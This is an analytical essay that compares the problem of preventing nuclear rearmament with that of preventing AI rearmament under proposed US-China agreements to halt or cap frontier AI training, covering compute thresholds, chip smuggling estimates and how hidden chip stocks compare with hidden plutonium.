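# How preventing AI rearmament differs from preventing nuclear rearmament

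## Rearmament after disarmament: the nuclear problem and its AI counterpart

In arms control, rearmament means rebuilding what an agreement removed. It has always been the hard part of nuclear abolition, because a state that takes apart its last warhead still has the physicists, laboratories, reactors and drawings it needs to build another. Strategists have argued since at least the early 1960s about whether nuclear zero, a world in which every state has verifiably given up its nuclear weapons, would be stable.

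Some AI researchers now propose that the United States and China stop or tightly cap the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their stronger successors. Such deep mutual restraint goes well beyond rules on how armies or companies use AI. It also raises a new form of the nuclear abolitionists' problem, because both countries would keep most of what they need to start again. For AI, rearmament means resuming the development that the agreement forbids.

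Nobody has signed such an agreement, so the AI side of the comparison rests on draft treaties, scenarios, models and measurements of today's industry. The nuclear side has a much longer record, but it is also partly conjecture because the world has not been without nuclear weapons since 1945.

### What dismantling leaves behind

The abolition of nuclear weapons returned to serious policy debate in January 2007, when four veterans of American security policy, Henry Kissinger, William Perry, Sam Nunn and George Shultz, argued for it in the *Wall Street Journal*. Barack Obama committed the United States to the goal in Prague in April 2009. Later that year Thomas Schelling, an American economist and one of the founders of deterrence theory, complained in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that hardly any of the new abolitionists asked why a world with no nuclear weapons should be safer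 than one with some. He thought the stability of a disarmed world deserved as much study as that of an armed one.

Schelling's analysis starts from a question he had first asked in 1976, which was whether India had the bomb. India had exploded a nuclear device a couple of years earlier and claimed to be interested only in peaceful explosions. Schelling argued that people who asked the question meant whether India had the expertise, staff, laboratories and equipment to produce a weapon if its government decided to. They did not much care whether it already had a finished one. He compared the case to the Swiss army, saying that Switzerland did not really have one but could have one tomorrow if it decided today.

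On this view, the useful answer to whether a government "has the bomb" is a schedule of how many weapons, of what yield, it could mobilise by what date, rather than a yes or no. The United States needed about five years to build its first two weapons. Schelling guessed in 2009 that India might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

Let N(t) be the number of weapons a state could have t days after deciding to build them (the notation is not Schelling's). Disarmament sets N(0) to zero but does not by itself change N(30) or N(365), and two states with no weapons can have very different curves. A treaty that counts only warheads covers only N(0).

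The rest of the curve depends on what Schelling called the mobilisation base, meaning the people, materials, plants and knowledge from which a disarmed state could rearm. He held that a world without nuclear weapons is impossible if it means a world without mobilisation bases. His evidence was the Second World War. Nobody had invented nuclear weapons in 1939, but within six years the United States had built the base, built the bombs and used them. A government that started over after abolition would already know how to make them. Schelling put "former nuclear powers" in quotation marks because such states would still be latent nuclear powers.

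Schelling left open whether shrinking mobilisation bases would help, and he did not argue that they must stay large. He wrote that settling the question would require working through how governments behave when they expect a war, when one breaks out and while they fight it, and he had not seen anyone do this. The answer isn't obvious, because a state has less to fear from a sudden dash to rearm if its rival needs five years to rebuild rather than five weeks, but if the state also needs five years, it has little with which to answer a rival that cheated by keeping something back.

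In arms control, a breakout is one party's decision to rearm, openly or in secret, before others can respond. Schelling took this danger seriously, partly because he thought governments could hide fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains an explosive chain reaction), and partly because he expected any grave crisis to set off a race to rebuild. In the disarmed world he described, governments would keep plans to mobilise at very short notice.

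Abolition's defenders mostly accept that the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons would survive, but they dispute what follows from it. Jonathan Schell, an American writer, based a proposal on this objection in *The Abolition* (1984). If every former nuclear power can rebuild, each knows that cheating would gain it only a short lead, so the shared ability to rebuild replaces the weapons as a deterrent. Schelling allowed that disarmed states could deter rearmament in this way by making it known that they would promptly match it. George Perkovich and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace concentrated, in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), on how states could verify and enforce a ban. An essay on the progressive news site Common Dreams doubts that a lone cheat would gain much. It argues that nuclear arsenals didn't help the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, the United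 States in Vietnam or Britain at Suez defeat opponents without nuclear weapons, so a small country with a few bombs is unlikely to be able to bully the world. These cases suggest that nuclear threats are poor tools for winning limited wars. They are less relevant to Schelling's main worry, a war between great powers that could all rebuild, in which one side might use its first few bombs to destroy the other's chance of catching up.

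Both camps treat the ability to rebuild as permanent, but they disagree about what other states could and would do between the decision to rearm and the first finished weapon. Proposals for restraining AI raise the same disagreement, although the mobilisation base is different.

### The MIRI draft: a cap on training and a limit on research

The fullest treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted articles for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done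 safely. They expect this could take decades.

The draft's main tool is a cap on training, the process that creates or improves a model. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The draft also bans further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed before the agreement, because developers could otherwise keep improving old models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Companies released both models in 2025, but nobody could lawfully train them again under the draft.

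To enforce the cap, the coalition would have to know where the computing power is. The draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors at the monitored facilities would check whether the chips are training new models or only running finished ones for users (inference).

A cap on computing power alone would not stop AI from becoming more capable, because better methods get more capability out of the same computation. The draft therefore also restricts research that contributes to frontier AI, and it requires the larger permitted training runs to use methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they argue that limiting either computing power or methods alone would only shift progress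 to the other.

These measures remove large training runs and some kinds of research. They leave finished models in use and chips and chip factories in place, and the draft explicitly allows applications such as self-driving cars. The researchers also remain, although many would have to change subject.

Scher and colleagues themselves raise the objection that keeping chips makes the breakout time too short, since a country that abandoned the agreement might build a superintelligence before others could stop it. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition scrapped existing chips and the supply chain behind them. They nevertheless keep the chips, partly to preserve the benefits of existing AI and partly because they think a milder agreement has better political prospects. They are betting that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement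 can make up for the shorter warning. They also concede that inspections can expose a secret violation but cannot stop an open one. The coalition could respond to an open violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and beyond those with whatever means its members have to disrupt the project.

### Plan A: a shared ceiling that rises

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published its own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists six authors, including Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Plan A is a year-by-year story, with technical supplements, about what would happen if the American government made good choices and everyone else behaved as they normally do. The AI Futures Project says it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead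 of 2030, when it would have arrived without the deal.

Like the MIRI draft, the story begins with a halt. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest with long quotations, each country publicly declares its compute (the processing capacity of its AI chips), and the whole world temporarily stops training new models but keeps using existing ones. The parties then negotiate at length over the terms for resuming training.

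Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes those terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he speaks for himself. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate nearly all the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. Companies in both countries keep training models there, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments raise together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause at systems about as capable as the best human minds. They use these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend, and move on to superintelligence around 2040 if they are satisfied they have solved it.

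Frontier companies also have to publish their algorithms instead of keeping their research secret, though the project advises against publishing the weights of frontier models, the numbers that make up a trained model. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, adds that data centres serving customers would stay private and that several companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities.

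Plan A thus removes speed, secrecy and the chance of a private lead, but very little hardware. The mobilisation base grows under the agreement, because the parties keep building data centres and training stronger models in them. In the scenario, the parties therefore arrange in advance for the compute to be destroyed if the deal dissolves, and place each power's new data centres in a country where its rival could easily seize them.

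The project's main reason for letting the base grow is that it does not expect the agreement to last. Its scenario also discusses a complete halt, called Plan S, and predicts that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. It cites the START treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which fell apart after some thirty years. Alexander adds the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years. The project argues that if restraint is going to end anyway, it is better to use the time to advance under supervision than to stand still and have the race restart in worse conditions. Another concern is that a secret effort could keep working throughout. Alexander reports an estimate that about 1.5% of existing chips could escape the count, and that a secret effort using them would need more than a decade to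 reach a decisive advantage.

The disagreement with MIRI comes down to how long a deal between these governments can hold, and whether stronger models, early in the deal, would help with safety or add to the danger. Neither group is dogmatic. In the discussion below the project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Scher and colleagues allow that their agreement may not last long enough, and that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's suspected secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty themselves.

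The two plans therefore define rearmament differently. The MIRI draft is designed to prevent any return to large-scale training before the danger has passed, and treats it as a violation. Under Plan A, the parties resume training together on a timetable, so a party is rearming only if it exceeds the shared ceiling or trains outside the inspected data centres. This makes inspection harder under Plan A, because an inspector who finds a large training run would have to judge how capable the resulting model will be, whereas under the MIRI draft the run itself is a breach.

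### A schedule for AI

Schelling's schedule carries over to both proposals with one large change. An AI schedule would list what a party could train, or what its systems could do, by a given date after it decided to break out. The MIRI draft's units allow a rough version. An H100 chip performs at most 989 trillion operations a second, and a common working assumption is that chips run at half their peak rate. At that speed, sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep together without monitoring, would need about four years to carry out 10^24 operations. A monitored data centre with 100,000 of them (an assumed size) would need less than six hours, and could complete a run a hundred times as large in about 23 days.

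These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast of a real breakout, which would also need data, good methods, skilled staff and a way past the inspectors. A training run of a given size also does not guarantee a given capability. Still, the figures show how much the schedule depends on what an agreement leaves in place. If a rule scatters chips into groups of sixteen, the curve rises over years. Gathering the chips in a few large, well-watched places makes them easier to inspect, but the curve then rises in days once the inspectors are gone.

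The main difference between the nuclear and AI curves is where they start. At nuclear zero, N(0) is zero. Under either AI proposal, the parties keep the models they already have, so the AI curve starts at whatever those models can do. Scher and colleagues touch on this when they compare their proposal with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. They write that the 1970 treaty works to contain an existing threat, while theirs is meant to prevent a threat from coming into existence. Because there is no superintelligence to dismantle, "disarmament" is a slightly loose word for giving up a line of work. A party that rearms would resume that work roughly where it stopped.

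As a result, the timing of an agreement matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues insist that a halt must come before anyone trains a system that is dangerous merely to run. After that, a cap on training would not be enough, and inspectors would also have to control the use of finished models. Nuclear abolition has no such deadline, because states could dismantle the same kinds of warhead under a treaty that took effect in 2040 as under one from 2010.

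### Where diplomacy stood in late November 2026

Neither proposal was close to adoption. The US and Chinese governments had begun to talk about AI, but on a much smaller agenda. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*), which suggests that it did not see the talks as a way to stop development.

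Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary and lead official on the US-China AI dialogue, described its purposes in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also said the countries would keep competing and should have no illusions about their differences.

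The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but that the governments announced no major breakthrough. Bessent then told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained this understanding. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

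The contest over chips continued during the same days. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes an interim American rule that tightened scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. Meanwhile, according to VOA, Trump had said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

None of this restrains development. Human control over military decisions is a rule about use, so a country could follow it fully while training ever larger models. The testing exchange and the incident channel are more relevant, because Scher and colleagues describe a staged route to their agreement that starts with confidence-building and transparency. The dialogue could optimistically be called an early step on that route, but an alert line is very far from foreign inspectors inside every large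 data centre, and neither government has said it wants to go that far. Another Trump-Xi summit was due in Miami in December.

People outside the two governments' negotiating teams called for a halt. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement asking for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence and urging researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, reposted it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence outright.

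A pause by Congress would bind only the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So an AI agreement has to keep outsiders from arming for the first time as well as keep its members from rearming, and the outsiders' pace limits how long the members can safely wait.

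### Four differences, and how to test them

People who doubt that nuclear lessons apply to AI usually point to one or more of four differences. One is that an AI model, unlike a bomb, needs no fissile material. The closest counterpart is the AI chip, which is expensive and specialised, and frontier developers need thousands of them. Most proposals depend on whether chips can serve as a chokepoint, an input so necessary, scarce and visible that controlling it controls the result.

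The two cases also differ commercially. A warhead has no civilian use, though reactors and enrichment plants do. Frontier AI is a commercial product, and Scher and colleagues count forgone benefits and losses to industry and financial markets among the costs of their plan. Customers would keep paying for data centres and engineers throughout a period of restraint, so a government that wanted to maintain the capacity to rearm would hardly need to budget for it.

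Unlike a dismantled warhead, a deleted model may survive elsewhere, because its weights can be copied like any other file. An inspector who watches someone delete one copy cannot tell whether others remain. The AI Futures Project cites a similar danger in advising against publishing frontier weights, which a secret project could use to start far ahead.

The last difference is that weapon designers have mostly worked in a few closed state laboratories, while AI researchers work for private companies in many places and change employers. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their draft would restrict. They think this helps inspectors, because the group is small enough to interview. A sceptic could fairly answer that it is also large enough to staff many secret projects.

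It is tempting to read the list as a verdict: no uranium, huge profits, files that anyone can copy and talent everywhere, so AI rearmament must be harder to prevent. That is too quick. A difference between two technologies matters here only if it changes the answer to at least one of four questions about a disarmed state:

- What remains after disarmament? This is the size and quality of the mobilisation base.
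- How long would rebuilding take? This is Schelling's schedule.
- How likely are others to detect the attempt in time? Discovery helps only if it comes early enough to leave room for a response.
- How strong is the temptation to rebuild? It depends on what a party would gain by moving first and lose by being caught, and on how much it fears that its rival is about to move.

The questions have to stay separate because one measure can improve some answers and worsen others. Scher and colleagues considered and set aside one such measure, scrapping all AI chips and the factories that make them. Much less would remain, and rebuilding might take a decade instead of a short sprint. An open rebuilding effort would also be easier to detect, since chip factories are hard to disguise. But the temptation to keep a secret stock would probably grow, because fifty thousand hidden chips might be the largest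 AI capability on earth if no others existed, whereas they matter little alongside tens of millions of declared chips.

Plan A's open research also has a mixed effect. If every frontier company must publish its algorithms, each government can see what the other's companies are working on, and a project that uses unfamiliar methods is more likely to attract attention. But a party that breaks out starts with the best methods of both countries. Its rival has the same methods and can also rebuild faster, so whether open research makes a breakout more tempting depends on whether the rival could catch up before the lead became useful.

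## Fissile material and AI chips as things to count and control

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) frames the objection that AI has no uranium in terms of excludability, or how far one party can keep a resource from others. Countries that hold plutonium and enriched uranium can refuse to supply them, and nobody can build a bomb without one or the other. The essay finds no equivalent in AI. It accepts that chips come closest, but argues that people already smuggle them, that Chinese companies can learn to make them, and that better software will make them matter less.

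These objections have some merit, but the comparison makes fissile material look easier to control than it is. Fissile material is a much better chokepoint against a country that has never had the bomb than against one that has just given it up. Chips have their own weaknesses as a chokepoint, but unlike plutonium, they need a great deal of electricity and don't last long.

### What makes fissile material controllable

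Engineering skill can reduce the amount of fissile material a bomb needs but cannot eliminate the need for it, and the few exotic alternatives are also made in reactors.

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium both have to be manufactured. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, and an enrichment plant has to raise that share, typically to around 90%. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a working reactor. A separate plant has to extract it chemically from the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that workers must handle it from behind thick shielding.

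Many countries have uranium ore, so AI Frontiers isn't quite right to describe the nuclear inputs as finite raw materials found in a few places. The plants that turn the ore into fissile material are scarce. Chips are similar, since silicon is one of the most common elements on earth but hardly anyone can build the factories that turn it into AI processors.

Nuclear plants are hard to hide, though a determined government can manage it for a while. Opponents of the Iranian government exposed an enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed another, inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. Outsiders found both plants before Iran had made any weapon-grade uranium.

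Inspectors also know roughly how much material a bomb takes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make one explosive device. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Specialists disagree about whether a skilled designer needs less, but their estimates differ by only a few kilograms.

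A government that wants its first bomb has to build a large plant and run it for a long time to produce the amount of fissile material that inspectors have defined in advance. This is what people mean when they call fissile material a chokepoint.

### The stock left over from the past

If all nuclear weapons were eliminated, a former nuclear power could rearm without a plant for making fissile material by keeping some of the material it made decades earlier. The world has roughly 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for more than 100,000 weapons, so a thousandth of it could make more than a hundred.

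Nobody can account for such a stock to within a thousandth. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a fifty-year history of American plutonium. The country had made or acquired about 111 tonnes, and the department's records listed 2.8 tonnes more than it could find by measuring, a gap known as an inventory difference. The likely causes are poor instruments in the early years, material stuck in pipes and filters, and waste that nobody measured properly. Still, 2.8 tonnes is 350 significant quantities, and this was a government checking its own records with full access to its own sites. Foreign inspectors would do no better, and they could not tell whether a gap came from accounting errors or from concealment.

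Schelling illustrated the problem with plutonium in a freezer. A state could keep enough for a weapon in an ordinary household object, and treaty inspectors cannot search every freezer in a country.

Harald Müller, a German political scientist who has written on disarmament, replied that guarded material leaves signatures, because no sane government would leave the core of a bomb where a thief or a disloyal officer could take it. It would want guards, passes, a secure building and a chain of command, and the people in that chain retire, quarrel and defect. The reply is good but limited, since every large country has thousands of guarded buildings and inspectors can't tell what is inside one from the presence of a guard. Signatures help most when something else, such as a gap in the records or an engineer who talks, has already given inspectors a place to look.

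South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then given them up. It finished six, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA inspectors then had to work out how much highly enriched uranium its pilot enrichment plant had produced. They went through years of operating records and compared the uranium that went in with the enriched and depleted uranium that came out. The figures did not match at first, but after more work the agency concluded in 1993 that South Africa's declaration was consistent with what the plant could have made.

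"Consistent with" is weaker than proof, and the conditions were unusually favourable. South Africa had one small plant, a few hundred kilograms of material and a government that wanted inspectors to believe it. An error of 2.5%, the American rate, would have been about ten kilograms, less than half a significant quantity. The same percentage of the American or Russian stock would be enough for hundreds of bombs, and more skilful inspectors could do little to reduce that margin.

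### Who makes AI chips

Production of new AI chips is even more concentrated than production of new fissile material. Nvidia, an American company, dominates chip design, with Google, Amazon and AMD behind it. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips these companies design. AI Frontiers notes that TSMC relies on one Dutch company, ASML, for its lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The processors also need fast memory mounted beside them, and the production forecast behind AI 2027 names three makers of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

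More than ten countries have enriched uranium, but only one company sells the most advanced lithography machines. This makes it easier for a few inspectors to monitor all new chip production than all new production of fissile material. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander calls monitoring new chips easy because the important firms are all in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on one of them. The two governments would tell the factories to ship only to licensed customers and send inspectors to make sure they did.

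AI Frontiers replies that the concentration is temporary because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up. Evidence from 2026 suggests they haven't yet. David Feith, a former American national security official, writes for the Hudson Institute that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the main Chinese designer, and that the gap could reach seventeen times by 2027. He adds that Huawei's latest chip still trails the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Feith has a stake in this comparison, since he credits American export controls for much of the gap and favours keeping them.

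His figures also describe single chips. A country can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more money and electricity, and China has its own fabricator, SMIC. For a treaty, the lag in chip quality matters less than which government has jurisdiction over the factory. Inspectors at SMIC would be dealing with a company that answers to the government they suspect, while TSMC is in Taiwan. If that government threw the inspectors out, it would still have a working chip factory, although it would need several of the factory's chips to match one of Nvidia's.

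### What smuggling has shown

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which provides some evidence of how well governments can track them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, gives the best recent estimate of smuggling. It counts computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would give the same performance. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI compute in China.

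Epoch AI built the estimate from two models. The first starts from indictments and news reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then scales up to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. Both models depend heavily on guesses about what investigators miss. In the first, Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a central guess of 25% based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

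The known cases come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for roughly 250,000. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors. That leaves an inventory difference of about 50,000 chips, much larger in proportion than the American plutonium gap. But Nvidia said in a statement added to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025) that it had visited Megaspeed's sites repeatedly and seen no evidence of diversion.

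Other estimates are consistent with this but add limited evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is similar, but it isn't independent because it borrowed parts of its market model from the CNAS study. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, documented fifty shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The larger allegations involve billions of dollars, which shows how little of the trade anyone has traced shipment by shipment.

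Some of the leakage has not involved smuggling. In June 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) described a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies buy chips through their subsidiaries in other countries. New guidance from the Commerce Department allowed firms that had bought controlled equipment without a licence to keep using it until further notice.

This is strong evidence that one country's export controls leak. It is weaker evidence about a treaty, because only one government backed the controls. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is legal once they are inside China. Under an agreement, the Chinese police would enforce the rule, which should shrink the grey market a lot. But this would not stop the Chinese state from hiding chips itself with the help of the police, which is what a suspicious rival would worry about most. It also would not stop a hidden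 American project, which would not need to smuggle anything.

### Could inspectors find the existing chips?

Controlling the factories would leave millions of chips already in use uncontrolled. Scher and colleagues reject the idea that governments could ignore these chips and wait for new production to far outnumber them. They argue that the number of chips that escape monitoring matters, whatever their share of the world total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would satisfy anyone, because the United States and China would each assume the other was holding chips back. In their draft agreement, intelligence agencies and police look for these chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

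The AI Futures Project estimates that 1.5% of existing chips could escape the count. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander gives two reasons why inspectors would find the other 98.5%. Most chips are in giant data centres that use whole power stations' worth of electricity, and the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and others would lead inspectors to the rest. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that a government could declare.

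The 98.5% is a modelling result that depends on strong assumptions. The project assumes that the American government carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips only a year before the deal. Under these assumptions, it estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% interval) of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The 1.5% in Alexander's account is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the estimate. China might obtain more than that if the American government were less competent or if China started diverting chips earlier.

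The forecast that a secret effort would need more than a decade depends mostly on how little compute it would have compared with others. In the scenario, the hidden Chinese project runs on about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has some 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. The project has roughly a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. The scenario also has the permitted companies advance mainly by adding chips rather than by inventing better methods, because methods, unlike chips, leak to a secret project. It gives such a project around a 10% chance of overtaking the best human experts by 2040 without being discovered. Someone who thinks that a small, clever team could reach the same result with much less compute has little reason to accept that figure.

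Epoch AI reckons that its median smuggling estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's AI compute, twice the share that Plan A expects to lose. The full interval runs from about 1% to about 7%, so at the end of 2025 the uncertainty about one country's illegal imports was several times larger than the entire margin that Plan A allows for hidden chips worldwide. Plan A's 98.5% estimate could still be right, since many smuggled chips are presumably in ordinary Chinese data centres that inspectors could enter under a deal. But it is an estimate of what two cooperating governments could achieve, and they would be starting from a much worse position.

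In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander defends the plan's chip controls and compares them to the American rules for medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and buyers register with the government, accept inspections and need permission to resell. He notes that the Trump administration had already introduced related rules in January 2026, including bank-style identity checks on chip buyers. Those rules were part of a policy for selling certain chips to China.

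### Ten bombs and 330,000 chips

If 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the total was around 22 million, and a hidden stock of 1.5% would be about 330,000. A hidden stock of plutonium for ten bombs would be 80 kg by the IAEA's measure.

| | Plutonium for ten bombs | 1.5% of the world's AI compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 80 kg | 330,000 H100-equivalents |
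| Bulk | About 4 litres of metal | About 40,000 servers weighing over 5,000 tonnes |
| Electricity | None | About 460 megawatts when running |
| Time before it loses its use | Thousands of years | Several years |

The electricity figure assumes that each H100 draws 700 watts and that the rest of the server and the cooling double this. The newest chips do more work per watt, so a stock of only those chips might need closer to 300 megawatts. But the world's stock has grown since. Nobody has published a measured total for late 2026, but AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected growth of 2.25 times a year, which was, if anything, slightly low, judging by the figure for 2025. At that rate the total would now be around 50 million, and 1.5% would be some 740,000 chips drawing about a gigawatt. Even the smaller stock would cost about $10 billion at Scher and colleagues' prices for 2025.

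A stock of 40,000 servers is too big to hide in a small space. Running them takes the output of a fair-sized power station, and nearly all of that energy leaves as heat. A government could spread the chips over many sites, each of which would look more like an ordinary data centre. But chips that are far apart are less efficient at training one large model, and every extra site needs its own power supply and technicians. Müller's point about guards applies more strongly to chips, because a secret data centre needs people to run it every day, while a vault of plutonium needs some people to watch it.

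The gap in this argument is that chips draw power only when they are switched on. A state could store them in a warehouse until it decided to rearm, and an inspector looking for heat and power lines would find neither. But stored chips lose their usefulness much sooner than stored plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so material that a state kept back in 2030 would still make a bomb in 2080. Modern warheads also use tritium, which has a half-life of about twelve years, but a simple fission bomb does not need it. Chips wear out under constant use, and large cloud companies write their servers off over roughly five or six years. Chips in storage wear more slowly, but they fall behind the chips in use elsewhere.

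How quickly hidden chips fall behind depends on the agreement. If declared compute kept growing by 2.25 times a year, a hidden stock that began as 1.5% of the total would be about 0.3% after two years and less than 0.03% after five. Plan A would get much of this benefit because it lets the declared stock grow. If an agreement froze the number of chips in the world, hidden chips would still age, but their share of the total would not shrink.

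Because chips age, factory inspections also help against cheating that took place before an AI agreement. A secret AI project needs replacement chips, so as long as inspectors control new production, its original stock shrinks and becomes more outdated each year. Shutting a reactor, by contrast, does nothing to plutonium it made thirty years ago. An AI agreement is therefore most vulnerable soon after it begins, when the hidden chips are new. If the first several years pass without a breakout, mistakes in the original chip count should matter less and less, unlike mistakes in a plutonium count.

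### How much is too much?

Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no comparable threshold, because a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Even a crude, outdated bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, but a data centre from 2020 does not.

The closest thing to a significant quantity in either plan is the MIRI draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. By the earlier calculation, sixteen H100s would take about four years to carry out such a run, so 64 would take about one year. Those 64 chips would cost around $2 million and use less electricity than a large supermarket. The 330,000 hidden chips in the example could do it in under two hours. As an absolute limit, the threshold would be harder to police than the nuclear one, because a university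 department with a grant could afford to break it.

But unlike 8 kg of plutonium, the threshold is not a measure of danger. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result becomes dangerous, so they set the limit low on purpose. Companies had already exceeded it several times by 2025 without a catastrophe. A cheat who goes slightly over the limit has broken the treaty but gained a model weaker than ones already in use. Doing something new would take far more compute. A run a hundred times the limit would occupy about 6,400 H100s for a year. The gap between the legal limit and real danger is a safety margin of unknown size, and it shrinks as developers learn to do more with less compute.

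Plan A uses a relative standard, which is whether a hidden project has enough compute, compared with everyone else, to pull ahead before others notice. By that standard, inspectors can safely miss 64 chips, or even 64,000, as long as the declared projects keep advancing. But the safe amount changes constantly with the capability of the legal systems, so two governments could disagree about it in good faith.

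AI Frontiers allows for one exception to its argument. If superintelligence were possible and gave its creator a lasting lead, AI would have a sharp threshold after all. Some quantity of chips would then be enough to reach that threshold, and inspectors would badly want to know the quantity, but no one can tell them what it is. For an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence, this may well be a worse problem than smuggling or Chinese production, because better policing can reduce those two but can't determine how many chips are enough.

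### Phones and laptops

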